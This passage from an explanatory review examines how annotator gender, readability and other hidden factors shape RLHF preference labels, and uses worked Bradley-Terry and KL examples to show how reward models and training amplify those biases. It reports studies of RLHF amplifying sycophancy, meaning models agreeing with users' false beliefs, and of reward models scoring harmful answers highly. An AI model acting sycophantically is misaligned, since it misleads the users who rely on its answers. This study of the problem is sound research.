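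*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) analysed labels from 252 annotators on 1,340 of these conversations. Its model, like the one in the POPQUORN reanalysis, gives each annotator and each conversation a separate baseline. It is also Bayesian, so it estimates how probable an effect is. With other traits held constant, it gave an 89% probability that women's and men's ratings differed in the estimated direction. The probability was 83% that the difference was more than negligible, but only 38% that it was large.

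The gap seemed to depend on ethnicity. White and South Asian women reported more safety problems than men of the same ethnicity, while East Asian women reported fewer. Homan and colleagues estimate that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe. That estimate rests on few people, because the dataset had only 24 East Asian annotators of any gender.

*GRASP* (2023) uses 104 of the same annotators to test whether members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. Its index divides agreement within the group by the group's agreement with everyone else, so a value of 1 means that group membership makes no difference. The index was 1.07 for men and 0.92 for women. Neither value differed significantly from those produced by randomly shuffling the annotators' demographic profiles.

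When the analysis combined gender with ethnicity, the index was 1.26 for White men but 0.75 for White women, and 1.20 for Latina women but 0.54 for Asian women. Women's low overall score may therefore reflect disagreement between groups of women. But the groups are tiny (there were nine White men), and only the result for White men remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

Annotators differed more by race than by gender in their ratings of one conversation. In it, a user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 61% of women and 55% of men called this unsafe, a gap smaller than its standard error given the sample of 57 women and 47 men. By race, 70% of Black annotators and 36% of White annotators called it unsafe.

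It is unclear how much differences in safety ratings would affect pairwise choices. They would probably matter most when one response is helpful but borderline and the other is a refusal, because the choice then depends on whether the annotator thinks the helpful response is safe. DICES has no such pairs, so it cannot show how often women and men would choose differently.

### Does gendered wording change the verdict?

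In *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues tested human and AI judges for gendered-content bias by inserting gender-biased content into answers.

In such a test, an annotator who stops preferring an answer because it now contains a sexist remark may be showing good judgement. It would be worrying if annotators overlooked the remark, because a reward model trained on their choices would not learn to penalise it. Pooling women's and men's verdicts can also mislead. If women rejected the altered answers and men did not notice the change, the combined result would look like mild disapproval from everyone.

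Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, ran a related test on AI judges only. They asked a language model which of two answers was better, then asked again after adding a statement about an answer's author, for example that the author was female, Black or homosexual. The answers stayed the same, so a changed verdict would mean that the stated identity had influenced the judge. This test is narrower than one of whether gendered wording inside an answer has an effect, and the behaviour of AI judges is not evidence about human annotators.

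PRISM contains many conversations about gender, but they don't isolate the effect of wording either. In one, a participant asked whether trans women should be allowed to compete professionally against other women. Two versions of Claude gave the same noncommittal answer, and the participant rated them 5 and 6 out of 100. The participant may have disliked the evasion, the suggestion that both sides had reasonable arguments, or the way the answer was written. Telling these explanations apart would require ratings of answers to the same question that differed in only one of these respects.

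## Do annotators prefer text that is easier to read?

People usually find simplified text clearer, but they do not always rate it as better. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the difficulty of AI responses and found that annotators gave slightly higher quality scores to the more complex ones. In two other studies, readers found AI-written text clearer than human writing even though its language was harder by standard measures, so organisation and tone may matter more than short words. No published study appears to test whether readability affects women's and men's choices differently.

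### Measuring readability

The best-known readability formula is Flesch Reading Ease, published by Rudolf Flesch in 1948:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Higher scores mean easier text, and most texts fall between 0 and 100. Suppose a user asks why ice floats, and a model gives two answers:

- "Ice floats because it is lighter than water. When water freezes, it takes up more space."
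- "Ice floats because water expands during solidification, which reduces its density relative to the surrounding liquid."

Both answers have 16 words. The first has two sentences and 21 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 8 − 84.6 × 1.3125 = 87.7. The second has one sentence and 34 syllables, so its score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 16 − 84.6 × 2.125 = 10.8. Splitting the second answer into two eight-word sentences would add only 8 points. The other 69 points of the gap come from its longer words.

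The formula ignores meaning. The first answer still scores 87.7 if "more" is changed to "less", which makes it false, or if the words within each sentence are shuffled. *A large-scaled corpus for assessing text readability* (Crossley, Heintz and colleagues, 2022) also criticises traditional formulas for ignoring how ideas connect across sentences and for relying on narrow samples. Flesch based his formula on 350 passages written for schoolchildren in the 1920s. A later version, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, converts the same two ratios into a US school grade, and its developers used 18 passages from Navy training manuals.

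Crossley and colleagues built a larger benchmark, the CLEAR corpus, from 4,724 short excerpts. They asked 1,116 teachers which of two excerpts a student would find easier to understand, and turned the 111,347 choices into scores with a Bradley-Terry model.

Language models match these scores fairly well. In *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, Trott and Rivière (2024) asked two models to rate each excerpt from 1 to 100 without showing them any examples. The ratings correlated with the teachers' scores at 0.76 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.74 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4 Turbo's ratings explained about 58% of the variation in the scores, compared with 36% for a combination of how common a passage's words are, how concrete they are and how early people learn them.

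Both correlations are higher than the 0.63 between two random halves of the teachers' comparisons. But scores based on half the comparisons are noisier than the full scores, so this does not mean that the models judge readability better than teachers do. With a standard correction, the estimated reliability of the full scores is 2 × 0.63 / (1 + 0.63), or about 0.77, so a perfect measure of what the teachers were judging would correlate with the full scores at about 0.88.

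*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared readability formulas and language models with teachers' scores on 1,000 of the CLEAR excerpts. It used Kendall's tau, which depends on how often two measures put a pair of texts in the same order. Tau was 0.37 for Flesch Reading Ease, 0.40 for a simple count of difficult words, and 0.59 for ratings by the model Llama 3.3. Ignoring ties, Flesch would order roughly 69% of pairs the same way as the teachers' scores, and Llama roughly 80%.

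This is partly because readers notice things that readability formulas cannot count. Belem and colleagues examined people's reasons for judging 90 explanations suitable for elementary school, high school or graduate readers. People mentioned vocabulary most often, but also helpful analogies and whether a topic required background knowledge.

Formulas may do even worse when texts are similar in difficulty. *IDEST*, a database of emotional short texts, includes 250 mostly easy English texts, with an average Flesch score of 81. The texts' Flesch scores correlated only weakly with readers' ratings of comprehensibility (|r| = 0.13). Two responses to the same prompt may often be just as close in difficulty. If a study finds no link between Flesch scores and annotators' choices, the formula may have missed differences that the annotators noticed.

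Readability ratings can also differ from how easily people actually read a text. Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, tracked the eye movements of 638 adults reading news articles in original and simplified versions. Traditional readability formulas and language models, including GPT-5, poorly predicted how much a given simplification would help. The best predictor was usually surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is given the words before it.

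### Why ease might affect a judgement

In psychology, processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information, which they can mistake for a sign that the information is true or good. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, but not the hard-to-read ones.

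Oppenheimer's *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006) is closer to preference annotation because it varied the wording. Readers judged authors to be less intelligent when the text used needlessly complex words.

A related finding failed to replicate. *Overcoming Intuition* (Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2007) reported that people solved more trick questions when the questions were printed in a hard-to-read font, apparently because the difficulty made them think more carefully. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. This weakens the hope that annotators will check a response more carefully because it is hard to read, though it does not refute the idea that easy statements seem truer.

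Annotators might also prefer responses written in difficult language. Hosking and colleagues suspected that annotators would take complex wording as a sign of an intelligent, knowledgeable writer and so trust the content more.

### Complexity and assertiveness in AI responses

To test this, Hosking and colleagues had five language models summarise news, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to use either short words, "as if you were talking to a child", or long words and technical terms, like an expert. In other conditions, they instructed the models to use a cautious or an assertive tone. One group of annotators scored the quality of the 1,500 responses from 1 to 5, a second group marked errors, and a third rated how complex and how assertive each response was. Annotators saw two responses at a time but scored each one separately, so the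 study measured ratings rather than pairwise choices.

Annotators gave slightly higher quality scores to responses written in complex language, and perceived complexity correlated with quality at 0.53. Assertiveness correlated more strongly, at 0.68, and the cautious responses scored worst.

The complexity result may partly reflect assertiveness, because annotators tended to rate simple responses as less assertive. If the complexity and assertiveness ratings correlated at 0.78 (0.53 ÷ 0.68), assertiveness alone could explain the whole link between complexity and quality. Adults may also have found text written for a child patronising. The experiment is therefore better evidence that annotators have no strong general preference for simple language than that they prefer difficult language.

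Hosking and colleagues also checked 300 responses for factual errors themselves, to estimate how many errors the annotators had missed. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused the task.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors according to annotators | Factual errors according to the researchers | Annotators' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
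| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive tone | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Language difficulty made little difference to how many factual errors annotators noticed. They marked about a fifth as many errors as the researchers did in simple responses and about a quarter as many in complex ones, even though they were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Tone mattered much more, with annotators marking over half as many errors as the researchers did in cautious responses but fewer than a tenth as many in assertive ones.

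Complex language seemed to hide repetition from annotators. They marked 3.2% of complex responses as repetitive, while the researchers marked 15.2%. For responses with no special style, annotators marked 3.2% and the researchers marked 5.1%.

Hosking and colleagues conclude that complex responses contained fewer factual errors than others, but their sample is too small to establish this. If they divided the 300 responses evenly, they checked about 60 per condition, and the gap between simple and complex responses is only about four responses. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of language difficulty on how well annotators spot errors.

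### Clearer text with longer words

Readers sometimes find one text easier when readability formulas rate the other as easier. *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations* (Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2025) compared professional fact-checking articles with articles by GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. In the study, 99 people in the United States each read five pairs of articles without knowing that AI had written half of them. The two articles in a pair addressed the same false claim, and the researchers chose pairs of similar length, averaging 351 words for the human articles and 334 for the AI ones.

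Participants found the language of the AI article clearer in 308 of 495 judgements (62%). Yet across the full collection from which the pairs came, the AI articles scored as harder to read on two readability formulas. Participants said they liked articles that were well organised and calm in tone, and that often put the main point first. They also praised the AI articles for using everyday terms, which is hard to reconcile with the formula scores.

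Many participants may also have formed a single impression of each article and used it to judge clarity, completeness and persuasiveness. They favoured the AI article for completeness in 307 judgements and for persuasiveness in 306, almost the same number as for clarity. Hosking and colleagues saw signs of this habit when they showed annotators responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators marked these responses as less factual, even though a mismatch with the prompt does not make a statement false.

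Zhou and colleagues report that AI articles with easier language were more likely to be rated clearer. For each one-unit increase in an AI article's Flesch–Kincaid difficulty relative to the human article, the odds of a more favourable clarity rating were multiplied by 0.658 (95% confidence interval 0.440 to 0.986). This result is fragile because the regression also included the Automated Readability Index, which counts characters instead of syllables, and that index had an odds ratio in the opposite direction, at 1.414 (0.935 to 2.139).

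The two formulas measure nearly the same thing, and the regression estimates each one's effect while holding the other constant. If both rise by one unit, the combined odds ratio is 0.658 × 1.414, or 0.93, which is close to no effect. The Flesch–Kincaid result is also one of 27 coefficients in the clarity regression, and one or two of those would probably reach significance by chance.

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) similarly found that text with longer words can seem clearer. Miletić and Falk asked GPT-3.5 to improve paragraphs from research papers on natural language processing, and 20 researchers in that field each compared 20 originals with GPT-3.5's versions. The researchers tended to find GPT-3.5's versions clearer, even though its rewrites of all 3,000 paragraphs tended to use longer words and words that people learn later in life.

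The table gives the size of each preference as Cohen's d, the average preference divided by its standard deviation. The last column shows the share of judgements that would favour the improved version for that d if preferences were normally distributed.

| Quality | Preference for the improved text (d) | Approximate share favouring it |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.38 | 65% |
| Excitement | 0.26 | 60% |
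| Authenticity | 0.12 | 55% |
| Trustworthiness | 0.10 | 54% |

The preference on trustworthiness fell just short of significance (p = 0.054). Some of the researchers clearly favoured the human originals on trustworthiness and authenticity, while others strongly favoured the AI versions. Miletić and Falk measured these four qualities without asking which text was better overall, so people who found a text clearer might not have chosen it overall. The p-values may also be too low, because the tests appear to treat 400 judgements from 20 people as independent, as the original POPQUORN analysis did.

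Readers agreed more when the AI's text was meant to be simpler. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), people from various scientific and technical fields compared research summaries with simplified versions and found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements (79%).

These results probably differ from those of Hosking and colleagues partly because the researchers asked readers different questions. A reader may call a text clearer because it is easier to understand, but still want more detail or authority from a good answer. The studies of clarity therefore can't show how much readability affects which of two responses annotators choose as better.

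### When is it right to prefer the easier response?

If two responses contain the same correct information, the one that is easier to read is usually better, because the reader learns it with less effort. To measure how strongly annotators prefer easier text, researchers would need pairs of responses that differ only in readability.

Language models can help produce such pairs. In a second experiment, Trott and Rivière asked GPT-4 Turbo to write an easier and a harder version of each of 100 excerpts, keeping the length about the same. On a scale from 1 to 5, 59 people gave the easier versions an average readability rating of 4.48, the originals 3.97 and the harder versions 2.50. However, Trott and Rivière did not check whether the rewriting had changed the meaning, and they asked people how readable the texts were rather than which they preferred.

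Without such controls, length can hide an effect of readability or create a false one. In the news articles used by Gruteke Klein and colleagues, simplification by teachers cut the average paragraph from 120 words to 97. Hosking and colleagues found that annotators preferred longer responses until repetition became a problem, so a simplified response's shorter length could cancel out any benefit from its easier language. In other data, longer text is harder. Belem and colleagues analysed 897 explanations by GPT-4 and found that people tended to assign the longer ones to a higher level of education. A preference for easy text in such data could be a preference for short text.

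Simplification can also remove information. In the study of scientific summaries, the AI sometimes replaced technical terms such as "NP-hard" with general descriptions. A phrase such as "very difficult to solve" loses the term's exact mathematical meaning. A biologist may reasonably prefer the general phrase, while a computer scientist may need the exact term. If the annotators are biologists and the model's users are computer scientists, the biologists' preference becomes a systematic bias in the training data.

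Annotators who miss an error may choose the response that contains it because it is easier to read, even if the easy wording did not make the error harder to spot. Suppose one answer about ice is easy to read but wrongly says that water shrinks when it freezes, and the other is correct but hard to read. If annotators notice the error 20% of the time and then always choose the correct answer, but otherwise choose the easier answer 65% of the time, the wrong answer wins 0.8 × 0.65, or 52%, of comparisons. The 65% is an assumption, but the 20% is close to the rate in the table of factual errors above.

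Difficult text may add random noise as well. *Tracing How Annotators Think* used mouse tracking to record how annotators read two responses before choosing one. They re-read a response in about half of all trials, most often the one they later chose. Annotators agreed less on comparisons that took longer to read. Difficult wording could be one cause, but annotators would also spend longer on long responses and close decisions.

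### Education, native language and gender

Simplifying text speeds up reading more for non-native English speakers than for native speakers. In the study by Gruteke Klein and colleagues, simplification cut the time spent looking at a word by 12 milliseconds for native speakers and 32 milliseconds for non-native speakers. For a 120-word response, this would save a native speaker at most about 1.4 seconds and a non-native speaker about 3.8 seconds. Simplification significantly increased the reading speed of 42% of native speakers and 69% of non-native speakers.

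These figures concern reading rather than preference, but they suggest that non-native speakers have more reason to favour responses that are easy to read. Hosking and colleagues recruited only native speakers, so their finding that complex responses scored slightly higher may not apply to other annotators.

There is less evidence about education. In the COVID-19 study, more educated participants were slightly more likely to find the AI articles clearer, but the difference was not significant (odds ratio 1.15, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.41). Neither this comparison nor the education effects in POPQUORN test whether readability matters more to people with less education.

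Men in the COVID-19 study were more likely than women to find the AI article clearer, with an odds ratio of 1.48 (1.05 to 2.09). If 60% of women's judgements favoured the AI article, about 69% of men's would. The formulas rated the AI articles as harder on average, so men may mind difficult language less, or they may have responded more strongly to the organisation or the neutral tone. The regression does not test whether the effect of readability differs by gender.

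The CLEAR corpus cannot settle this question either, because 970 of its 1,116 teachers were women, and the teachers judged what would be easier for students rather than what they themselves preferred. Zhou and colleagues recorded both gender and readability, so a reanalysis of their data could test whether the two interact. But with only 36 men and 62 women, it would probably detect only a large difference.

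## How does a bias in comparisons become a bias in the reward model?

A reward model learns how often annotators choose one response over another, whatever their reasons. Random mistakes shrink the difference in reward between two responses, but the better one still scores higher. A preference that only some annotators hold affects the reward in proportion to the share of labels they supply, so the mix of annotators can determine which response scores higher. The reward fully reflects a bias that all annotators share. When developers then train a language model on those rewards, a slight preference in the labels can show up in almost every response.

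The Bradley-Terry model gives the size of each effect. Solving its formula for the difference between two scores, the reward gap, gives

reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of labels that favour response A over response B. An even split gives a gap of 0. The examples below assume that there are enough labels to measure p exactly and that the reward model can match it. In practice most pairs have a single label and the model has to infer p from similar pairs, so real gaps are less exact.

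### Random mistakes

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, but random slips reverse 10% of all labels. A keeps nine tenths of its own labels and gains a tenth of B's:

0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66

The reward gap falls from ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85 to ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.66. It stays positive, as it would at any rate of random flips below 50%.

Collecting more labels reduces the scatter but does not restore the lost part of the gap, because the share still settles at 66% rather than 70%. The loss is also larger for stronger preferences. If 95% of annotators prefer A, the same slips reduce its share to 86% and the gap from 2.94 to 1.82. That is a loss of 38%, compared with about 20% for preferences close to an even split. Random mistakes therefore shrink the penalty for a serious error more than the penalty for a slight flaw in style.

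Labelling errors that go in one direction are more dangerous than random ones. If 30% of the labels that should favour A go to B, and none go the other way, A's share drops from 70% to 0.70 × 0.70 = 49% and the gap turns slightly negative. With random flips at the same rate, A would still get 58% of the labels. One-way errors are plausible when one response's faults are harder to notice, as with the assertive responses in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

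### Women and men with different preferences

Now suppose that 60% of women and 45% of men prefer A. In a pool with equal numbers of women and men, A's share is 52.5% and the reward gap is +0.10. In a pool that is 90% men, A's share is

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.45 = 0.465

and the gap is −0.14. The reward model now ranks B first, although neither women nor men have changed their minds. With these preferences, the order reverses once men supply more than two thirds of the labels.

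The 15-percentage-point difference is invented and probably too large for most pairs, since women and men were within two points of each other on everyday dilemmas. If 51% of women and 49% of men preferred A, moving from an even pool to one that is 90% men would change the gap only from 0 to −0.03.

Most of the annotator pools with published figures are fairly balanced by gender. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed the contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT and received 19 replies. They could not legally select these contractors by demographic criteria. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a survey of two groups at Anthropic, a small one that regularly did high-priority tasks and a larger one that mostly tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*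 (2022) gives figures for the annotators of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, all of whom lived in the United Kingdom.

The main exception is a dataset built by volunteers in an open-source community. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that 89.1% of the annotators who answered its survey identified as male. The survey had 270 answers and reached people through the project's Discord channel, so it may over-represent the most active members.

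A balanced pool of annotators is hard to recruit. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a newer dataset of comparisons from 3,603 people in five countries. The team aimed for equal numbers of women and men. The recruiting company could usually invite a balanced group, but participation rates varied by country and age, and the Indian sample ended up 69% male. The team also selected a subset of 2,215 people that is close to its targets for gender, age and ethnicity in each country, except for a shortage of older people in France and Italy.

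| Annotator pool | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Anthropic, regular annotators (28 people) | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Anthropic, other annotators (115 people) | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| Sparrow | 45% | 54% |
| OpenAssistant | 89.1% | at most 10.9% |
| Community Alignment, all countries | 59% | 38% |
| Community Alignment, India | 69.0% | 30.1% |

Community Alignment's all-country figures are averages weighted by national sample size. Non-binary people are almost absent from these pools. The InstructGPT percentages match nine men, eight women and one person of another gender, and Anthropic's two groups included one non-binary person in total. The annotator pool for *HPSv3* (2025), a dataset of preferences between images, was 56% female.

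With the invented preferences above, only the OpenAssistant pool would clearly reverse the order of A and B, giving a gap of about −0.13 if all its other annotators were women. The Indian sample would give a gap very close to 0.

The calculation needs the share of labels, which can differ from the share of people. A small number of users made a large part of OpenAssistant's contributions, and one annotator in Community Alignment completed 249 conversations when the median was 26. Gender can also affect which prompts enter the data when annotators write their own. In PRISM, women and men raised some topics at different rates.

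None of these figures describes the annotators behind today's most popular models. Lambert notes that professional workforces produce the preference data for those models, and that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and a description of how its developers collected it.

### How one score combines conflicting preferences

An annotator's gender is an example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's income, mood or reading of the instructions can be hidden context too. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning combines such differences according to a voting rule called the Borda count.

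The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the other responses. If the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and can give each response any score, it ranks the responses by their Borda counts.

That order can conflict with a majority vote. Suppose 60% of annotators are men who prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% are women who prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows how often each response wins.

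| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most annotators prefer A to B, yet B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers it to C. The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these choices put B about 0.3 above A, which implies that 58% of annotators would choose B over A, but only 40% do. No set of three scores can reproduce the percentages for all three pairs. If the dataset contained only A and B, A would score higher. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which others the annotators saw.

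The Borda count also rewards strategic voting. If the men in this example falsely claimed to prefer C to B, the average for B would fall to 40% and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

A choice also doesn't show how much the annotator cares. The team imagines a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for students from low-income families. In this example, 80% of users have high incomes, find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 points to the average user, but 80% of annotators would choose the answer that leaves it out. The reward for mentioning the grant, minus the reward for omitting it, is ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39, so training pushes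 the chatbot to leave it out.

The learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when the hidden differences behave like random noise with the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a match in general, even with unlimited comparisons, because strong and weak preferences can produce identical choices. If 60% of women and 45% of men choose A, we cannot tell from the labels whether the women who chose it preferred it strongly or only slightly.

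An experiment by the same team shows the effect of hidden context on a trained reward model. In a public Anthropic dataset, annotators judged half of the comparisons on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness, but the reward model's input doesn't indicate which half a comparison came from. The researchers trained one model on each half and a third on both, then tested them with prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52.4% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 3.7%, and the combined one in 25.1%. Annotators had different instructions for the two halves, so the halves conflict more sharply than women's and men's preferences are likely to.

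### A bias that all annotators share

In the third case, two answers are equally good, but annotators choose the one that is easier to read 58% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.58/0.42) = 0.32 in favour of the easier answer. Adding annotators would only make the estimate of this gap more precise, and balancing the pool by gender would not remove it if women and men shared the same preference. The 58% is assumed, because none of the readability studies measured this choice directly.

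A bias can also come from the conditions in which people work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material may change what annotators reward, for instance by making them favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If f is the fraction of labels that people give in such a state, and δ is the change in their probability of choosing A, then

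observed share for A = normal share + f × δ

Suppose A and B would normally split the labels evenly, annotators give 20% of labels under strain, and strain raises their chance of choosing A by 15 percentage points. A's share then rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or three percentage points, to 53%. The reward gap between A and B becomes 0.12, however many labels the developers collect.

Shared conditions may also make annotators' judgements correlated, which is a separate problem. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey statistics to show how correlation reduces the amount of information in a sample:

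effective sample size = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of annotators, each giving one label, n is the number of annotators in each cluster (such as a team with the same employer and schedule), and ρ is the correlation within a cluster. With 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the labels carry only about as much information as 48 independent labels.

Correlation does not increase the average three-point shift, but it makes the shift harder to detect. With 1,000 independent labels and a nearly even split, the standard error of the observed share is 1.6 points, just over half the size of the shift. With 48 independent labels, the standard error is 7.2 points, and the shift is too small to distinguish from noise. Checks based on agreement would not catch it either.

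The paper presents a hypothesis with illustrative numbers. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among annotators who compare AI responses. But the formula applies to any shift that annotators share. If tired annotators chose easier text more often, for example, it would give the effect of that preference on the reward.

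### How training magnifies a small gap

A reward gap of 0.32 may seem harmless, since it corresponds to a 58–42 split. But reinforcement learning does not aim to reproduce that split. It looks for the language model that maximises

average reward − λ × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and the coefficient λ sets the price of moving. At the optimum, the odds of giving one answer rather than another are

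new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / λ)

With a gap of 0.32 and a coefficient of 0.1, the odds of the easier answer rise about 25-fold. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives the easier one about 96% of the time. The table shows how much this depends on the coefficient.

| KL coefficient (λ) | Odds of the easier answer multiplied by | Probability of the easier answer, from an even start |
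|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 636 | 99.8% |

With a coefficient of 1, the trained model gives the easier answer exactly as often as annotators chose it. Any smaller coefficient exaggerates their preference.

The same calculation applies to the other examples. At a coefficient of 0.1, the random flips have little effect, because A's odds still rise about 760-fold, compared with about 4,800-fold without them. The gender balance of the pool matters much more. Starting from even odds, a model trained on labels from equal numbers of women and men gives answer A 73% of the time, compared with 20% for one trained on the pool that is 90% men. Even when the gender difference is small, with 51% of women and 49% of men preferring A, the mostly male pool lowers A's probability from 50% to 42%. Strain among annotators raises A's probability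 from 50% to 77%.

Magnifying the bias can also make a worse answer more likely. Suppose the harder answer is better, and annotators with no bias towards easy text would choose it 60% of the time. After training on their choices, the easier answer would have a probability of 2%. Adding the readability bias of 0.32 to the easier answer's score would raise that probability to 30%.

These results rest on strong assumptions: the reward model matches the annotators' choices exactly, the starting model can produce both answers, and training reaches the optimum. The coefficient also has a fixed meaning only if developers don't rescale the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the coefficient.

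Real training runs can fall far short of the optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. Ouyang and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.02 for InstructGPT. With that coefficient, the formula gives a roughly ten-million-fold increase in the odds of the easier answer. They trained the model for 256,000 episodes of one response each, and mixed in ordinary text prediction to preserve its other abilities. The formula also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum.

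### When does a biased reward change behaviour?

A language model can write many easy answers and many hard ones, with different rewards within each group. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens in this more general setting. Their subject is a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics of training applies to any feature that a response either has or lacks, including easy wording. The change in the probability of that feature at the optimum is

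change = q × (1 − q) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where q is the starting probability of the feature, m₁ is the average of exp(reward/λ) among responses that have it, m₀ is the same average among those that lack it, and Z is the average over all responses. In the readability example, q is 0.5, m₁ is 25.2, m₀ is 1 and Z is 13.1. The change is 0.25 × 24.2 / 13.1, or 46 percentage points, which again takes the easier answer from 50% to 96%.

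When training pressure is weak, the feature becomes more common if responses that have it get higher rewards on average. Strong pressure can reverse this, because the exponential gives much more weight to the highest rewards. Suppose half of the outputs are easy answers and half are hard. Every hard answer has a reward of 0, while 99% of easy answers have −0.1 and 1% have 1. Easy answers have a lower average reward, and with a coefficient of 1 training makes them slightly rarer. With a coefficient of 0.1, the 1% with high rewards raise the share of easy answers to over 99%, the opposite of what the average rewards would suggest.

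Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in average reward back to the annotators. Only comparisons between a response with the feature and one without it matter. For each such pair, they take the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that annotators choose the response with the feature, and average over the pairs. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, responses with the feature have a higher average reward exactly when this average log-odds is positive.

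Because the number averages log-odds rather than wins, a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. If easy answers win 57% of the labels in nine of ten pairs and 5% in the tenth, they win almost 52% overall, but their average log-odds is −0.04. When choices do not fit the model, as in the example with three answers, the number must exceed a positive threshold that grows with the reward model's average error.

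The team also derived the smallest change to the trained model that stops training from making the feature more common. It amounts to subtracting a penalty from the reward of every response with the feature. In the readability example, the penalty would be 0.32, the size of the gap. The correction requires a reliable way to detect the feature, and the team did not test it in training.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible causes of annotators' bias towards sycophantic answers. Annotators may favour an answer that seems supportive, or they may share the user's false belief. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as in PRISM, but the team has not tested this conjecture.

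Their experiments concern the step from reward to behaviour. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave agreement higher average scores on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, but favoured correction on most.

Next, the researchers had a model write several new responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more responses made the winner more likely to agree with the user on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This method, called best-of-N, has no KL coefficient to limit the reward's effect and depends only on the order of the rewards. If easy and hard answers were equally common and every easy one scored even 0.01 higher than every hard one, the best of five would be easy 97% of the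 time.

A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before. These results support the prediction that the direction of the reward gap determines which way behaviour changes. They do not show that annotators' choices caused the gap, because the researchers used existing reward models rather than training new ones on labels with a known bias.

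## Does annotator gender leave a trace in trained models?

In the most direct experiment so far, language models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic text than the same models trained on men's. Evidence from finished reward models is harder to interpret. Their agreement with users varies less by gender than by age, education or religion. Many score gender stereotypes above the alternatives, but nobody has linked this to the annotators' gender. Some of a reward model's values come from the language model it was built on, before any annotator was involved.

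### How women and men rated the same responses

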